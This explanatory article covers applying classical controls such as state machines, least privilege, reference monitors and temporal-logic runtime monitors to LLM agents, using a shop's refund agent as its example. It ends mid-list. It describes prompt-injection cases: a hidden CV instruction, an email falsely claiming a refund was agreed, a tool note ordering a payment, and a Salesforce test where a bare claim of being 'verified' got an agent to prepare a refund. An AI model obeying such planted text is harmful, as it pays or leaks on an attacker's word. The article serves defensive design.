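# Classical software-engineering controls for LLM agents: state machines, least privilege and separation of duties

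## What an LLM agent is and which controls are being borrowed

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool can be a database query, a web search, a command on a computer or a bank payment. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle paperwork. Because an agent takes actions, its mistakes can cost money or destroy files.

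Agent developers have therefore borrowed controls that engineers invented for ordinary programs, and a few that banks and auditors invented for people. They fix the order of steps in advance, give each component only the permissions its task requires, divide sensitive operations between several parties, ask a human for approval and keep a log. Each control addresses a particular kind of failure and relies on assumptions about the component it restrains. Those assumptions are harder to make when the component is a language model.

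### The agent loop

Take a shop that uses an agent for refunds. The agent reads a customer's email, looks up the order, proposes a refund, obtains approval if the amount is above 100 euros, pays, and writes to the customer. Around the model sits an orchestration framework, the ordinary software that runs the loop, holds the state of the task and connects the tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and a refund agent would work in the same way:

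1. The framework builds a prompt: the shop's instructions, a description of the available tools and the customer's email.
2. Software converts the prompt into tokens (whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words) and feeds them to the model, which produces new tokens.
3. The new tokens form either a final message or a tool call, a structured request such as "look up order 4417". The model has no connection to the order database. It can only write the request.
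4. The framework carries out the request and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The model runs again on the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the output contains no further tool call.

In Codex, each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. The framework shortens the history only when it nears the model's context limit. So the customer's email, which the agent read at the start, is normally still in the prompt when the model writes the request to pay.

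Step 2 involves chance. Many continuations of a text are reasonable, and a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If x is the prompt and y₁ … yₙ are the output tokens, then

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

An LLM agent can produce a request to refund 40 euros or one to refund 4,000, since both are strings of tokens. Training and clear instructions can make the second very unlikely. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) formally defines a model as a function from a sequence of token vectors to a probability distribution over actions, including tool calls. A developer can remove the random sampling by having the software always take the most likely token,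 but that token may still change when the customer words the complaint differently.

### One stream of text, and prompt injection

The shop trusts its own instructions and has no reason to trust a stranger's email, but the model processes both in much the same way. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), sources with different levels of trust end up in a single token sequence, which passes through the same layers of the network. Frameworks do label the parts. Codex, for example, gives every item in the initial prompt a role. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. But the labels are also input to the model, and their effect depends on what the model has learned to do with them.

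Prompt injection exploits this by putting text that the model treats as an instruction into the data an agent reads. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. A dishonest customer could hide a line in an email telling the refund agent that the shop has already agreed to pay 95 euros.

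In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigate why role labels don't stop prompt injection. They examined several models with probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages inside different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. The probes still classified injected text by the role it imitated. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

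Older software had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's text is added. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this solution does not transfer to LLMs because natural language has no grammar that marks some words as commands and others as data, and because training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

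Pant and colleagues go further and prove an impossibility result. If an observer sees one of the model's internal vectors and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each equally likely beforehand, the lowest achievable error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce the same vectors and 0 if they produce each vector equally often. At a TV of 0.9, even the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time. From this and two further steps, they conclude that no defence working entirely inside such a model can guarantee that changing only a text's encoding will never alter a decision about tools or permissions.

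The theorem is weaker than it may sound. The overlap is obvious for single words, since "refund" has the same starting vector in the shop's instructions and in the email, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the deeper vectors, where the model has mixed in context. The theorem rules out a guarantee without giving a failure rate. The single stream is also a design choice. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) trained two small models to take their inputs in separate streams, and injections succeeded less often on nearly every benchmark, though some still succeeded. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers the problem unlikely ever to be fully solved. The theorem's most useful part here is probably its list of exceptions, which includes any system where a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

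### Chance, error and attack

A deterministic component gives the same output whenever it gets the same input in the same state. An engineer can test it, or sometimes prove what it will do. The output of a probabilistic component is a draw from a distribution, and statements about it hold at some rate. (A model that always takes the likeliest token is repeatable in principle, but customers rarely send the same email twice, so a shop still knows its behaviour only as a rate.)

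Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain how this weakens security. They ask the reader to imagine relying on a processor's ability to mark memory as data that must never be executed, if that protection worked only most of the time. If a guard blocks 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

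That calculation assumes an attacker. Reliability concerns the errors an agent makes on its own, such as reading "two kettles, one broken" and refunding both, while security concerns the errors an attacker makes it commit. Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that commercial operating systems had controls only against accidents, because their designers had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic.

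For the shop, a trial on ten thousand ordinary emails gives a fair estimate of the first kind of error but very little information about the second, because an attacker does not pick emails at random. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective real attacks to social engineering, in which someone manipulates an employee into doing something. Some controls help with both problems, as a cap on refunds limits the loss whatever the cause. Others can reduce one problem and worsen the other. For example, running the model again after a refusal may correct a random mistake, but it also gives an attacker another try.

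### Rules in prompts and rules in code

The shop can write "never pay more than 100 euros without approval" into the prompt. This makes the model less likely to attempt such a payment, perhaps much less likely, but it can still break the rule, and how often it does has to be measured. The shop can also put the rule into the payment software, which then refuses any payment above 100 euros that has no recorded approval, whatever the model writes.

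Nearly all recent writing on agent security makes this point. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful practices that don't create a hard boundary. Christodorescu and colleagues add that training a model never to do something also gives only statistical assurance. Codex uses both kinds of rule. The prompt describes the sandbox, an environment that limits the files and network a program can reach, and the sandbox itself confines the commands the agent runs. Third-party tools run outside that sandbox and must provide their own protection.

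An enforced rule usually takes the form of a policy gate, which is deterministic code outside the model that allows, refuses or escalates each proposed action. The gate enforces exactly what its author wrote, so a 100-euro limit on refunds doesn't stop a fraudulent refund of 95 euros.

### Controls that fix the order of work

One group of borrowed controls comes from the ordinary ways engineers structure how a program runs. A directed graph represents a job as steps, with arrows showing which step may follow which. A state machine has a finite set of states and rules for which events move the system from one state to another. Often a transition has a guard, a condition that must be met before the transition can happen. In the shop, the states might be "order found", "refund proposed", "approved" and "paid", and a refund of 150 euros would have no transition from "refund proposed" directly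 to "paid". The model could still choose the amount and draft the letter.

A workflow engine runs such a process over hours or days and saves its progress, so that a crash after the payment does not cause a second payment. Engineers developed these tools mainly for reliability. They wanted to know every path a program could take and to recover when a machine failed partway through.

### Controls from security engineering

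The other family descends from work on the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, where people with different permissions used one machine. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote its best-known text in 1975. As Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts, it grew out of an article of the previous year in which Saltzer had drawn five principles from a system called Multics. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, list eight:

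- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple enough to inspect line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule permits it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object for authority.
- Open design: never rely on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys instead of one.
- Least privilege: give every program and user only the privileges the job requires.
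- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection easy enough that people use it correctly as a matter of routine.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings more than as absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a second look. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not caught on.

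Complete mediation requires a mechanism to check each access, and Anderson had already described one, the reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device with a list of what the user may do. Anderson required that the system always invoke the mechanism implementing the monitor, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for engineers to be sure their analysis and tests are complete.

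Anderson applied the three requirements for a reference monitor to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so it failed the requirement that the check always be in force. The operating system itself could be counted as the monitor, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. In an agent, the policy gate acts as the monitor. A second language model used as the gate would have trouble meeting the third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to verify, though it might still be useful as an adviser.

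### The case for carrying the old principles over

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that designers should deliberately apply the 1975 principles to agents, because these principles guided defenders of earlier technologies, including the internet and mobile apps. The authors count storing code and data in the same memory as a root cause of software vulnerabilities, and similar mix-ups later produced injection attacks on websites. Agents blur the line between code and data again because text drives their planning.

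In their proposed design, AgentSandbox, a persistent agent keeps the user's personal profile and has no direct contact with outsiders. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent, passes it only the data the task needs and discards it afterwards. A firewall with fixed rules inspects all traffic between the temporary agent and outside services. If a compromised flight-search tool returns a note ordering a $500 payment, the note reaches an agent that has little data to leak and won't carry the instruction into later tasks.

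The historical argument is a good reason to try the principles, but it is weaker evidence that they will work as well on agents as they did on operating systems. In AgentSandbox, for example, the policies that decide which personal data to release are prompts, which the system refines by trying them and adjusting to the results. Only the firewall is fixed, so part of the design's least privilege depends on a model following a prompt. Governments have meanwhile begun to describe agents in the older vocabulary. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published guidance that lists privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the risks (CISA, 2026).

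### What the controls assume about a component

Classical controls were easier to design because their designers could assume four things about the component. The first is that its needs are known in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the maker of a phone app selects its permissions from a list before anyone installs it, and that a reviewer can compare those permissions with the code. It is harder to list the permissions an agent needs when its task arrives as a sentence.

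These controls also rely on identity. Permissions belong to a principal, the person or program on whose authority an action is taken, and Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal "the unit of accountability". Anderson's monitor likewise depends on positive identification of every user at all times. An approval or log entry is useful only if the name on it still refers to the same party later.

Engineers also expect repeatable behaviour. A component that passed its tests should handle the same cases the same way later, and a process that resumes after a crash should continue as it would have without the interruption.

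The last assumption is that two people checking the same action make independent errors. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that with two keys in separate hands, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise the information. If a clerk and a supervisor each approve one in 100 bad refunds, both should approve the same bad refund only one time in 10,000, but only if the supervisor's errors are independent of the clerk's.

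## State machines and directed graphs as the agent's control flow

Before a state machine can control an agent, someone has to know the steps of the job. This is realistic for refunds, because the shop knows that it must find an order before refunding it and that a supervisor approves large amounts. Writing those steps as a state machine lets software enforce them.

### The formal definition

A finite state machine has five parts, written (S, Σ, δ, s₀, F):

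- S is a finite set of states.
- Σ is a finite set of events that the machine can receive.
- δ is the transition function. It takes a state and an event and gives the next state, δ: S × Σ → S.
- s₀ is the start state.
- F is the set of end states, a subset of S.

The machine is in exactly one state at a time. A subway turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, a passenger's push locks it again, and pushing a locked turnstile changes nothing. In practice δ often has no value for some pairs of state and event. These gaps make the machine a control because the software rejects those events. For example, if δ has no value for "payment requested" in the state "order found", the shop can't pay at that point.

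A plain state machine stores only its current state. To distinguish a refund of 99 euros from one of 101, it would need a separate state for every amount, so engineers add stored data, guards and actions. *Statecharts* (Harel, 1987) gives the basic form, in which the system moves from state A to state B when an event occurs, if a condition is true at that moment. With an action added, a transition becomes (s, e, g, a, s′), meaning that when event e occurs in state s and guard g is true of the stored data, the software carries out action a and enters state s′. The machine stays deterministic as long as no event can enable two transitions at once.

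### The refund agent as a machine

The shop's agent could have eight states. It starts at "new email" and ends at "closed" or "with staff".

| State | Tools the model may call | Event and guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| New email | search orders | search finds an order by this customer | Order found |
| New email | search orders | third search fails | With staff |
| Order found | read order, propose refund | proposal arrives, no higher than the price paid | Refund proposed |
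| Refund proposed | request payment | bank confirms payment, amount at most 100 euros | Paid |
| Refund proposed | request approval | supervisor approves | Approved |
| Refund proposed | request approval | supervisor refuses | Refused |
| Approved | request payment | bank confirms payment | Paid |
| Paid or Refused | write to customer | letter goes out | Closed |

Most of these events come from ordinary software: the order database, the supervisor's form and the bank. The model supplies requests. If it requests a payment while the machine is in the "order found" state, the framework finds no such transition and returns an error. For a payment above 100 euros, the framework must check the guard before it contacts the bank. It should also take the amount from the stored proposal, so that the model can't propose 40 euros and then request 400.

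A simpler design lists only which tool may follow which. *Turnslide* (2026), a method for generating practice conversations for tool-using models, shows why this is too weak. In its example, a car's engine may start only if the doors are locked and the brake pedal is down. A rule that checks only the preceding tool call could let the engine start right after the pedal goes down, even if the doors are unlocked. In *Turnslide*, a language model writes the state machine in two calls, one for the states and one for the guards and transitions. This is convenient for generating data, but a shop using the method to protect payments should have a person read the guards.

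### Acyclic graphs, cyclic graphs and statecharts

A state machine diagram is a directed graph whose nodes are states. In agent frameworks, a node more often stands for a piece of work, such as "look up the order".

In a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. Software can therefore sort the nodes so that every arrow points forward and run each node at most once, which guarantees that the run finishes if every node does. But a DAG cannot express "ask for the order number again until it matches". A cyclic graph can, but it may run forever, so the developer has to add a limit.

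Harel's statecharts limit the growth of the diagram. Suppose the shop also tracks whether it is waiting for a reply (three states) and where the returned parcel is (four states). A flat machine needs a state for every combination, 8 × 3 × 4 = 96. A statechart keeps the three parts side by side, each with its own current state, and needs only 8 + 3 + 4 = 15 states. It can also group states inside a larger one, so a single arrow for "customer withdraws the complaint" covers every state before payment. An event in one part can also trigger a transition in another. Harel demonstrated these features on his own digital wristwatch.

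### How LangGraph runs a graph

LangGraph is a widely used orchestration framework from the company LangChain. *Building LangGraph* (Campos, 2025) explains why its developers considered but rejected existing schedulers. Schedulers like Apache Airflow handle only acyclic graphs, while an LLM agent works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and repeating. Workflow engines such as Temporal were closer to what the developers needed, but they could not stream partial output to a waiting user and added a delay between steps. A precursor of LangGraph had also behaved unpredictably when several nodes ran at once.

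The developers settled on an algorithm based on Pregel, Google's method for large computations on graphs. Data sits in named channels, and each channel has a version number that rises whenever its content changes. A node is a function that subscribes to one or more channels. The framework then works in rounds:

1. It compares each channel's version with the version its subscribers last saw, and selects the nodes that have something new to read.
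2. It runs those nodes in parallel and gives each one its own copy of the data.
3. Each node changes only its own copy.
4. When all of them have finished, the framework applies their updates to the channels in a fixed order and raises the version numbers.

The run ends when no node has new input or when it reaches a step limit, which the developer can set. Reaching the limit raises an error, according to LangChain.

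Suppose two nodes in the refund graph look up the order and the customer's earlier refunds at the same time. According to LangChain's documentation, neither node can read the other's update until the next round. The node that proposes a refund therefore starts from the same merged data whichever database returned its result first. Without this rule, the agent might occasionally propose a refund before the customer's history had arrived, and the developer would have trouble reproducing the fault. Campos wanted to ensure that the framework never caused variation in an agent's output, although the model still can.

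### Typed steps and a switch in Microsoft's framework

Microsoft Agent Framework does more of its checking before a workflow runs. Microsoft (2026) describes workflows as graphs of executors, which are units of work with declared input and output types. In an example that cancels an order, one executor takes a cancellation request and returns an order, and the next takes an order. If a developer connects two executors whose types don't match, the program won't compile. The graph can't be changed once it is built. Microsoft distinguishes these workflows, whose path the developer defines, from agents, whose steps the model chooses during the run. A workflow can contain agents.

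Types catch mistakes in the wiring. They can't catch the wrong customer's order, which is still an order.

The framework's switch sends a result to different executors depending on its content. In Microsoft's example, a spam detector labels an email. Legitimate mail goes to an assistant that drafts a reply, spam goes to a spam handler, and a default case sends everything else to a handler for uncertain messages. If a language model does the labelling, the workflow's path depends on a sampled output.

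The *Edges* page of Microsoft's documentation for the framework includes code for reading such a verdict. The model returns structured text with a field marking the email as spam or not, and a condition on each edge compares that field with the value it expects. If the text is malformed, the condition returns false and the workflow doesn't follow the edge, which is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. But if the message is of an unexpected kind, the Python version returns true so that the workflow doesn't reach a dead end. This does little damage in an email sorter, but if the edge led to a payment, the same line would let through any kind of message the developer hadn't foreseen.

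### Gates at Salesforce, and control flow as plain code

Salesforce encountered the weakness of relying on a model's verdict when it attacked its own refund agent. Mui recounts in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* that an engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. Salesforce now controls its agents at two levels. At the graph level, developers define the nodes and the transitions between them, and place hard gates on some of the transitions. At the node level, they choose the model, tools and instructions for one task, and require the node to end in a defined way however the model reasons inside it. Execution passes the identity gate only when a verification function returns success, so a user can no longer get through by persuading the model.

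Mui suggests asking how much subjectivity each step can tolerate. Verifying a customer's identity should leave no room for interpretation, the wording of a request for an order number can leave a lot, and routing falls somewhere in between. Salesforce uses small fine-tuned models of about 8 to 32 billion parameters for many routing decisions, and they often answer in around 50 milliseconds. Mui calls their accuracy strong but doesn't give the error rate, which a company would need to know.

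Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a model should never run the loop. Their example is a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. A model in charge of the job may fetch one page twice, miss another or stop early. With a three-line loop in ordinary code, the language runtime guarantees a visit to all eight pages, and the program calls the model only to write the summaries. A model's control errors also accumulate over a long job. A real agent can notice and repair some of them, but the three-line loop has no comparable error rate.

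Unlike LangGraph, where a developer declares the nodes and edges beforehand, LLM-as-Code builds the graph of calls during the run. A model's judgment can lead one function to call another, which may call the model again, but the code inside each function stays fixed.

Qi and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop computer. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 15 steps, it completed 93.5% of browser tasks, 80.0% of tasks that span several applications and 100% of operating-system tasks. The public leaderboard entry for the same model, with up to 100 steps, completed 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7%. The new agent also manages its context differently, so the fixed loop may not explain the whole gain.

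### What the structure prevents

A graph can rule out skipped steps. An engineer can check this by removing the state "approved", setting the amount to 150 euros and seeing whether any route still leads to "paid". With eight states, a program can try every route in an instant, but there is no equivalent check for a prompt.

The structure also restricts loops, through a step limit or a rule such as the shop's maximum of three searches. A limit caps the number of steps but not what the agent does in them, so an agent with 25 steps could still send 25 unwanted emails. The state machine also blocks tool calls that the current state doesn't allow, such as a payment before anyone has found an order.

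The graph controls the agent only if every action must pass through it, a requirement called complete mediation. If the agent also has command-line access to the bank password, it can pay without going through the graph. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), results under strict enforcement depend on whether the compiled state is correct rather than on whether the agent obeys it.

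### A permitted path and a correct path

Suppose the shop adds a switch. A model labels each complaint "damaged", "late" or "changed mind", and the ticket follows the matching branch. If the model mislabels 2% of tickets, about 200 out of 10,000 take the wrong branch.

Each of those 200 paths is permitted. A customer whose kettle arrived broken goes to the "changed mind" branch, where the agent asks her to return it at her own expense and deducts the delivery charge from her refund. Every type matches and every guard on that branch is true. The log shows an orderly run from "new email" to "closed", so the shop will probably learn of the mistake only if she complains again or somebody rereads her first email.

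Let P be the set of paths that the machine allows from its start state to an end state, and let c(x) be the correct path for ticket x. The machine guarantees that the path taken is in P, but how often that path equals c(x) depends on the model. If a ticket passes k routing decisions, each wrong with probability q and independent of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Three decisions at 2% give 5.9%, or about 590 tickets in 10,000. Adding branches for more control can therefore increase the number of misrouted tickets.

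Forcing the model's answer into a fixed format doesn't help much. Qi and colleagues point out that a schema guarantees the form of a control decision but not its correctness, so a model can label a broken kettle "changed mind" and still satisfy the schema. A default branch helps only when the model reports that it is uncertain, so it misses confident mistakes. The 2% figure also comes from ordinary customers, but someone who wants a particular branch can write their email to get it.

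The shop can reduce the harm by letting the model decide less. The carrier's records show whether a parcel was late, and the order database shows what the customer paid, so code can settle both. Only the model (or a person) can tell from an email that "it rattles and smells of burning" means damage. The shop can also put guards close to the payment that recheck the stored facts, whichever branch the ticket came through. These guards limit the harm from a wrong branch, provided the facts they check don't come from the same model's label.

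### Whether a graph improves the work

One reason to use a graph is to prevent forbidden actions. Developers have also hoped that a graph would help the model perform better, and the evidence for this has changed as models have improved.

*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a state machine to guide models that answered questions by querying a database. The machine made the model look at the tables, write a query and verify the result, with a separate state for errors and a cap on the number of transitions. GPT-3.5 solved 63.7% of the tasks this way, at about a fifth of the cost of ReAct, the ordinary loop of reasoning and tool calls, with which it solved 50.7%. GPT-4 rose from 60.2% with ReAct to 69.3% with StateFlow. Rewriting the ReAct prompt to follow a similar order brought GPT-3.5 to 57.7%, so part of the benefit came from having a good procedure at all. The same rewriting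 did not help GPT-4.

StateFlow also redefines the transition function to take the entire message history, rather than one event from a finite list as in a classical state machine. The function is written δ: S × Γ* → S, where Γ* is the set of all possible histories. Some transitions use a simple rule, such as searching for the word "Error" in the last output. When the text is too varied for a rule, another model call picks the next state. The set of states is still finite, but a developer can no longer list every input that leads from one to another.

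Two years later, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, found the opposite effect with a stronger model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same customer-service procedures under two conditions. In one, LangGraph showed the model the instructions for one node at a time and made an extra model call at each fork to choose the edge. In the other, the prompt contained the whole procedure, and the model chose its own path through it. They ran 200 simulated conversations per procedure in each condition. A conversation failed if a judge model scored its task completion at three or lower out of five.

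| Procedure | Failures with LangGraph | Failures with the procedure in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 nodes) | 24% | 11.5% |
| Technical support (14 nodes) | 9% | 0.5% |
| Insurance claims (55 nodes) | 17% | 5% |

In the insurance failures, a claim sent down the wrong branch at intake led to the wrong questions, then the wrong coverage assessment, and was left unresolved. Other conversations skipped phases or looped. The judge was also a Claude model and might have been biased towards its own unconstrained style, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 rescore all the conversations. The prompt scored significantly higher in 11 of 15 comparisons, and LangGraph in none.

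This is good evidence against feeding a capable model its instructions one node at a time, but much weaker evidence against enforcing the procedure with a state machine. The customers were simulated and the agents had no tools, so no conversation could end in an unauthorised payment. Dennis and colleagues accept that orchestration may still be useful when agents act on outside systems. The shop can put the whole refund procedure in the prompt, so that the model can take later steps into account, and still keep the state machine in the software that issues refunds.

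### Tasks whose steps nobody knows in advance

The refund procedure can be written out on one page, but a procedure for finding the cause of a software fault cannot, because each finding determines what to look at next. A fixed graph for such a task either omits a step that turns out to matter or allows so many transitions that it hardly restricts the agent. Qi and colleagues concede that open-ended research and brainstorming may go better when the model selects the next step.

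One reply is to fix only the outer cycle and leave the model free within each state. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent for engineering simulations, where computing the stresses in a metal part, for example, may take a model dozens of operations and much trial and error. Its state machine has states for generating operations, verifying them, refining them after a failed check and asking an engineer. Inside a state, the model reasons and calls tools as it likes. The specific steps of the simulation are in a plan that the agent drafts for the engineer to approve, and the two can revise it during the run. The machine therefore needs no rules for modelling a metal part, only the rule that the agent must verify a step before building on it. The system passed 16 of 18 runs on six problems, with another agent playing the engineer. Much still depends on the verification, which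 the model does partly by inspecting an image of its own work.

Another reply is to let the agent add states to the graph during the task. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a puzzle from developmental psychology, in which they had to find out which objects switch on a machine, and by what rule. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. One agent had no graph, and a second had a graph with four states (explore, combine, evaluate and verify). A third had the same graph plus monitors, in which a smaller model scored the recent evidence from 0 to 10 and added a new state, such as "the rule may have changed", if the score was 6 or higher.

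In the hardest version, with 50 attempts per agent, the fixed graph raised accuracy from 73.3% to 93.9% in attempts where the agent had seen evidence of the new rule. But over all attempts, the agent with the fixed graph was the least accurate of the three, at 68%. Its thorough exploration usually triggered the rule change, and in 28% of attempts the agent then answered without exploring further. The monitors cut this to 6%, and overall accuracy rose to 90%. The software checked only that the graph allowed each move between states. It left the model to determine whether exploration was finished, so it could permit an early answer that was wrong.

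The growth also had limits. Alderete and colleagues had written the four possible additions beforehand, and the monitors brought no reliable benefit when the machine worked only 70% of the time or depended on the order of the objects. Developers might instead learn the graph from earlier runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact state machines from records of such runs and uses them to predict an agent's next step or an approaching failure. Such a state machine describes what agents have usually done, so it may omit a rare but legitimate refund or include a common bad habit.

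If the graph can change during a run, engineers also lose one advantage of a fixed graph, which is being able to check every route in advance. The shop could still require any new route to "paid" to pass through the same guards. It would then enforce a few rules about the order of actions and leave the rest of the path to the model.

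## Runtime monitors that refuse out-of-order actions

A runtime monitor is a policy gate that records earlier actions, so it can allow a call at one point in a run and refuse the same call at another. If the shop used one instead of its full state machine, the model could search, read and draft letters in any order, and the monitor would refuse only calls that broke a rule.

A state machine rejects any event its author left out, while a monitor normally allows any action that no rule forbids. This makes a monitor easier to fit to open-ended work, but it violates the principle of fail-safe defaults, so forgetting a rule does more damage than leaving an event out of a state machine. Separately limiting which tools the agent may call reduces this risk.

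### One rule over six calls

Take the rule "no refund before identity is verified". Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, use nearly the same rule for a retail agent, which must verify a customer before it opens that customer's order. For refunds, it becomes a statement about every step t of the run:

Every call that refunds an order must come after a verification call that returned the owner of that order.

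Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A short version is G(refund → O verified), where G means "always" and O means "at some earlier time". This version doesn't track which customer was verified, so once the agent had verified any customer, it could refund anybody's order. The longer version prevents this, as a sequence of six calls shows. Order 4417 belongs to Ana and order 4502 to Ben.

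| Proposed call | Customers verified before it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up order 4417 | none | allow |
| 2. Refund order 4417 | none | refuse |
| 3. Verify customer (result: "not found") | none | allow |
| 4. Verify customer (result: Ana) | none | allow |
| 5. Refund order 4417 | Ana | allow |
| 6. Refund order 4502 | Ana | refuse |

The monitor stores only the list of verified customers. It adds a name only when the verification software returns one, so neither the failed attempt in call 3 nor model output stating that the customer is genuine changes the list. It looks up each order's owner in the order database.

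### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. More exactly, any run that breaks the property does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The identity rule is a safety property because a payment to an unverified stranger remains a violation even if the agent verifies them afterwards.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every approved refund is eventually paid." No matter how a run has gone so far, some continuation would still satisfy the property. After a week without payment, the agent could still pay the refund the next day. Many everyday requirements combine safety and liveness. "Pay each approved refund exactly once" means at most once, which is safety, and at least once, which is liveness.

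*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a rule language for agents. One example rule requires every search to be followed eventually by a citation. No call in the middle of a run can break that rule, so the software checks it only after the run ends.

### Schneider's theorem and edit automata

Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor which can only stop a run can enforce safety properties and nothing else. Suppose a monitor stops every run that breaks some property and never stops a run that satisfies it. When a run breaks the property, the monitor must stop it after finitely many steps. That decision depends only on the steps so far, so the monitor would also stop every other run that begins with them. Since it never stops a run that satisfies the property, all of those runs must break it too. The property is therefore a safety property, meaning that every run that breaks it has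 a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.

In 2005, Jay Ligatti and colleagues described edit automata, monitors that can suppress an action and let the run continue, or insert an action of their own. They can enforce more policies than monitors that can only stop the run. If a shop requires a log entry for every payment, an edit automaton can write the missing entry itself, or hold the payment until the model requests the entry and then release both.

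*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* applies these results to agents. A gate that refuses a call and lets the agent continue can suppress wrong actions but cannot insert the right ones. Insertion helps when ordinary software can determine the missing action, such as a log entry with a fixed form. But the missing step in an agent's work often requires the model, for example to work out what a confused customer wants, and then the monitor has nothing to insert.

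### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule names a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The software hooks into LangChain's agent loop before an action, after its result and at the end of the task. Conditions are ordinary functions that can read the record of the run so far.

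A rule can respond by stopping the run, asking the user, carrying out a predefined action, or returning the problem to the model for another attempt. The predefined action is an insertion in Ligatti's sense. Returning the problem lets the model decide again, even though the rule was meant to restrain it, but the framework can check its next proposal.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 came from two categories in which the agent had written harmless code despite the instruction. Excluding those categories, the rules caught about 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless, so roughly one alarm in six was unnecessary. They had also written the rules from descriptions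 of the same risks, so the test only shows whether rules catch the risks their writers anticipated, and an attacker would look for others.

With the rules in place, a household robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories. Without them, its completion rate was as high as 79%, for breaking and dropping things. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules added only milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the handwritten rules had prevented violations in all eight.

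### Agent-C restricts what the model can generate

AgentSpec waits for a complete proposal. Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, intervenes while the model is still writing the call:

1. The model generates the name of a tool and then its arguments, under a grammar that permits only well-formed calls.
2. The framework looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. It translates the rules, the calls so far and the proposed call into a logical formula, and a solver determines whether the formula can be true.
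4. If it can, the call goes ahead.
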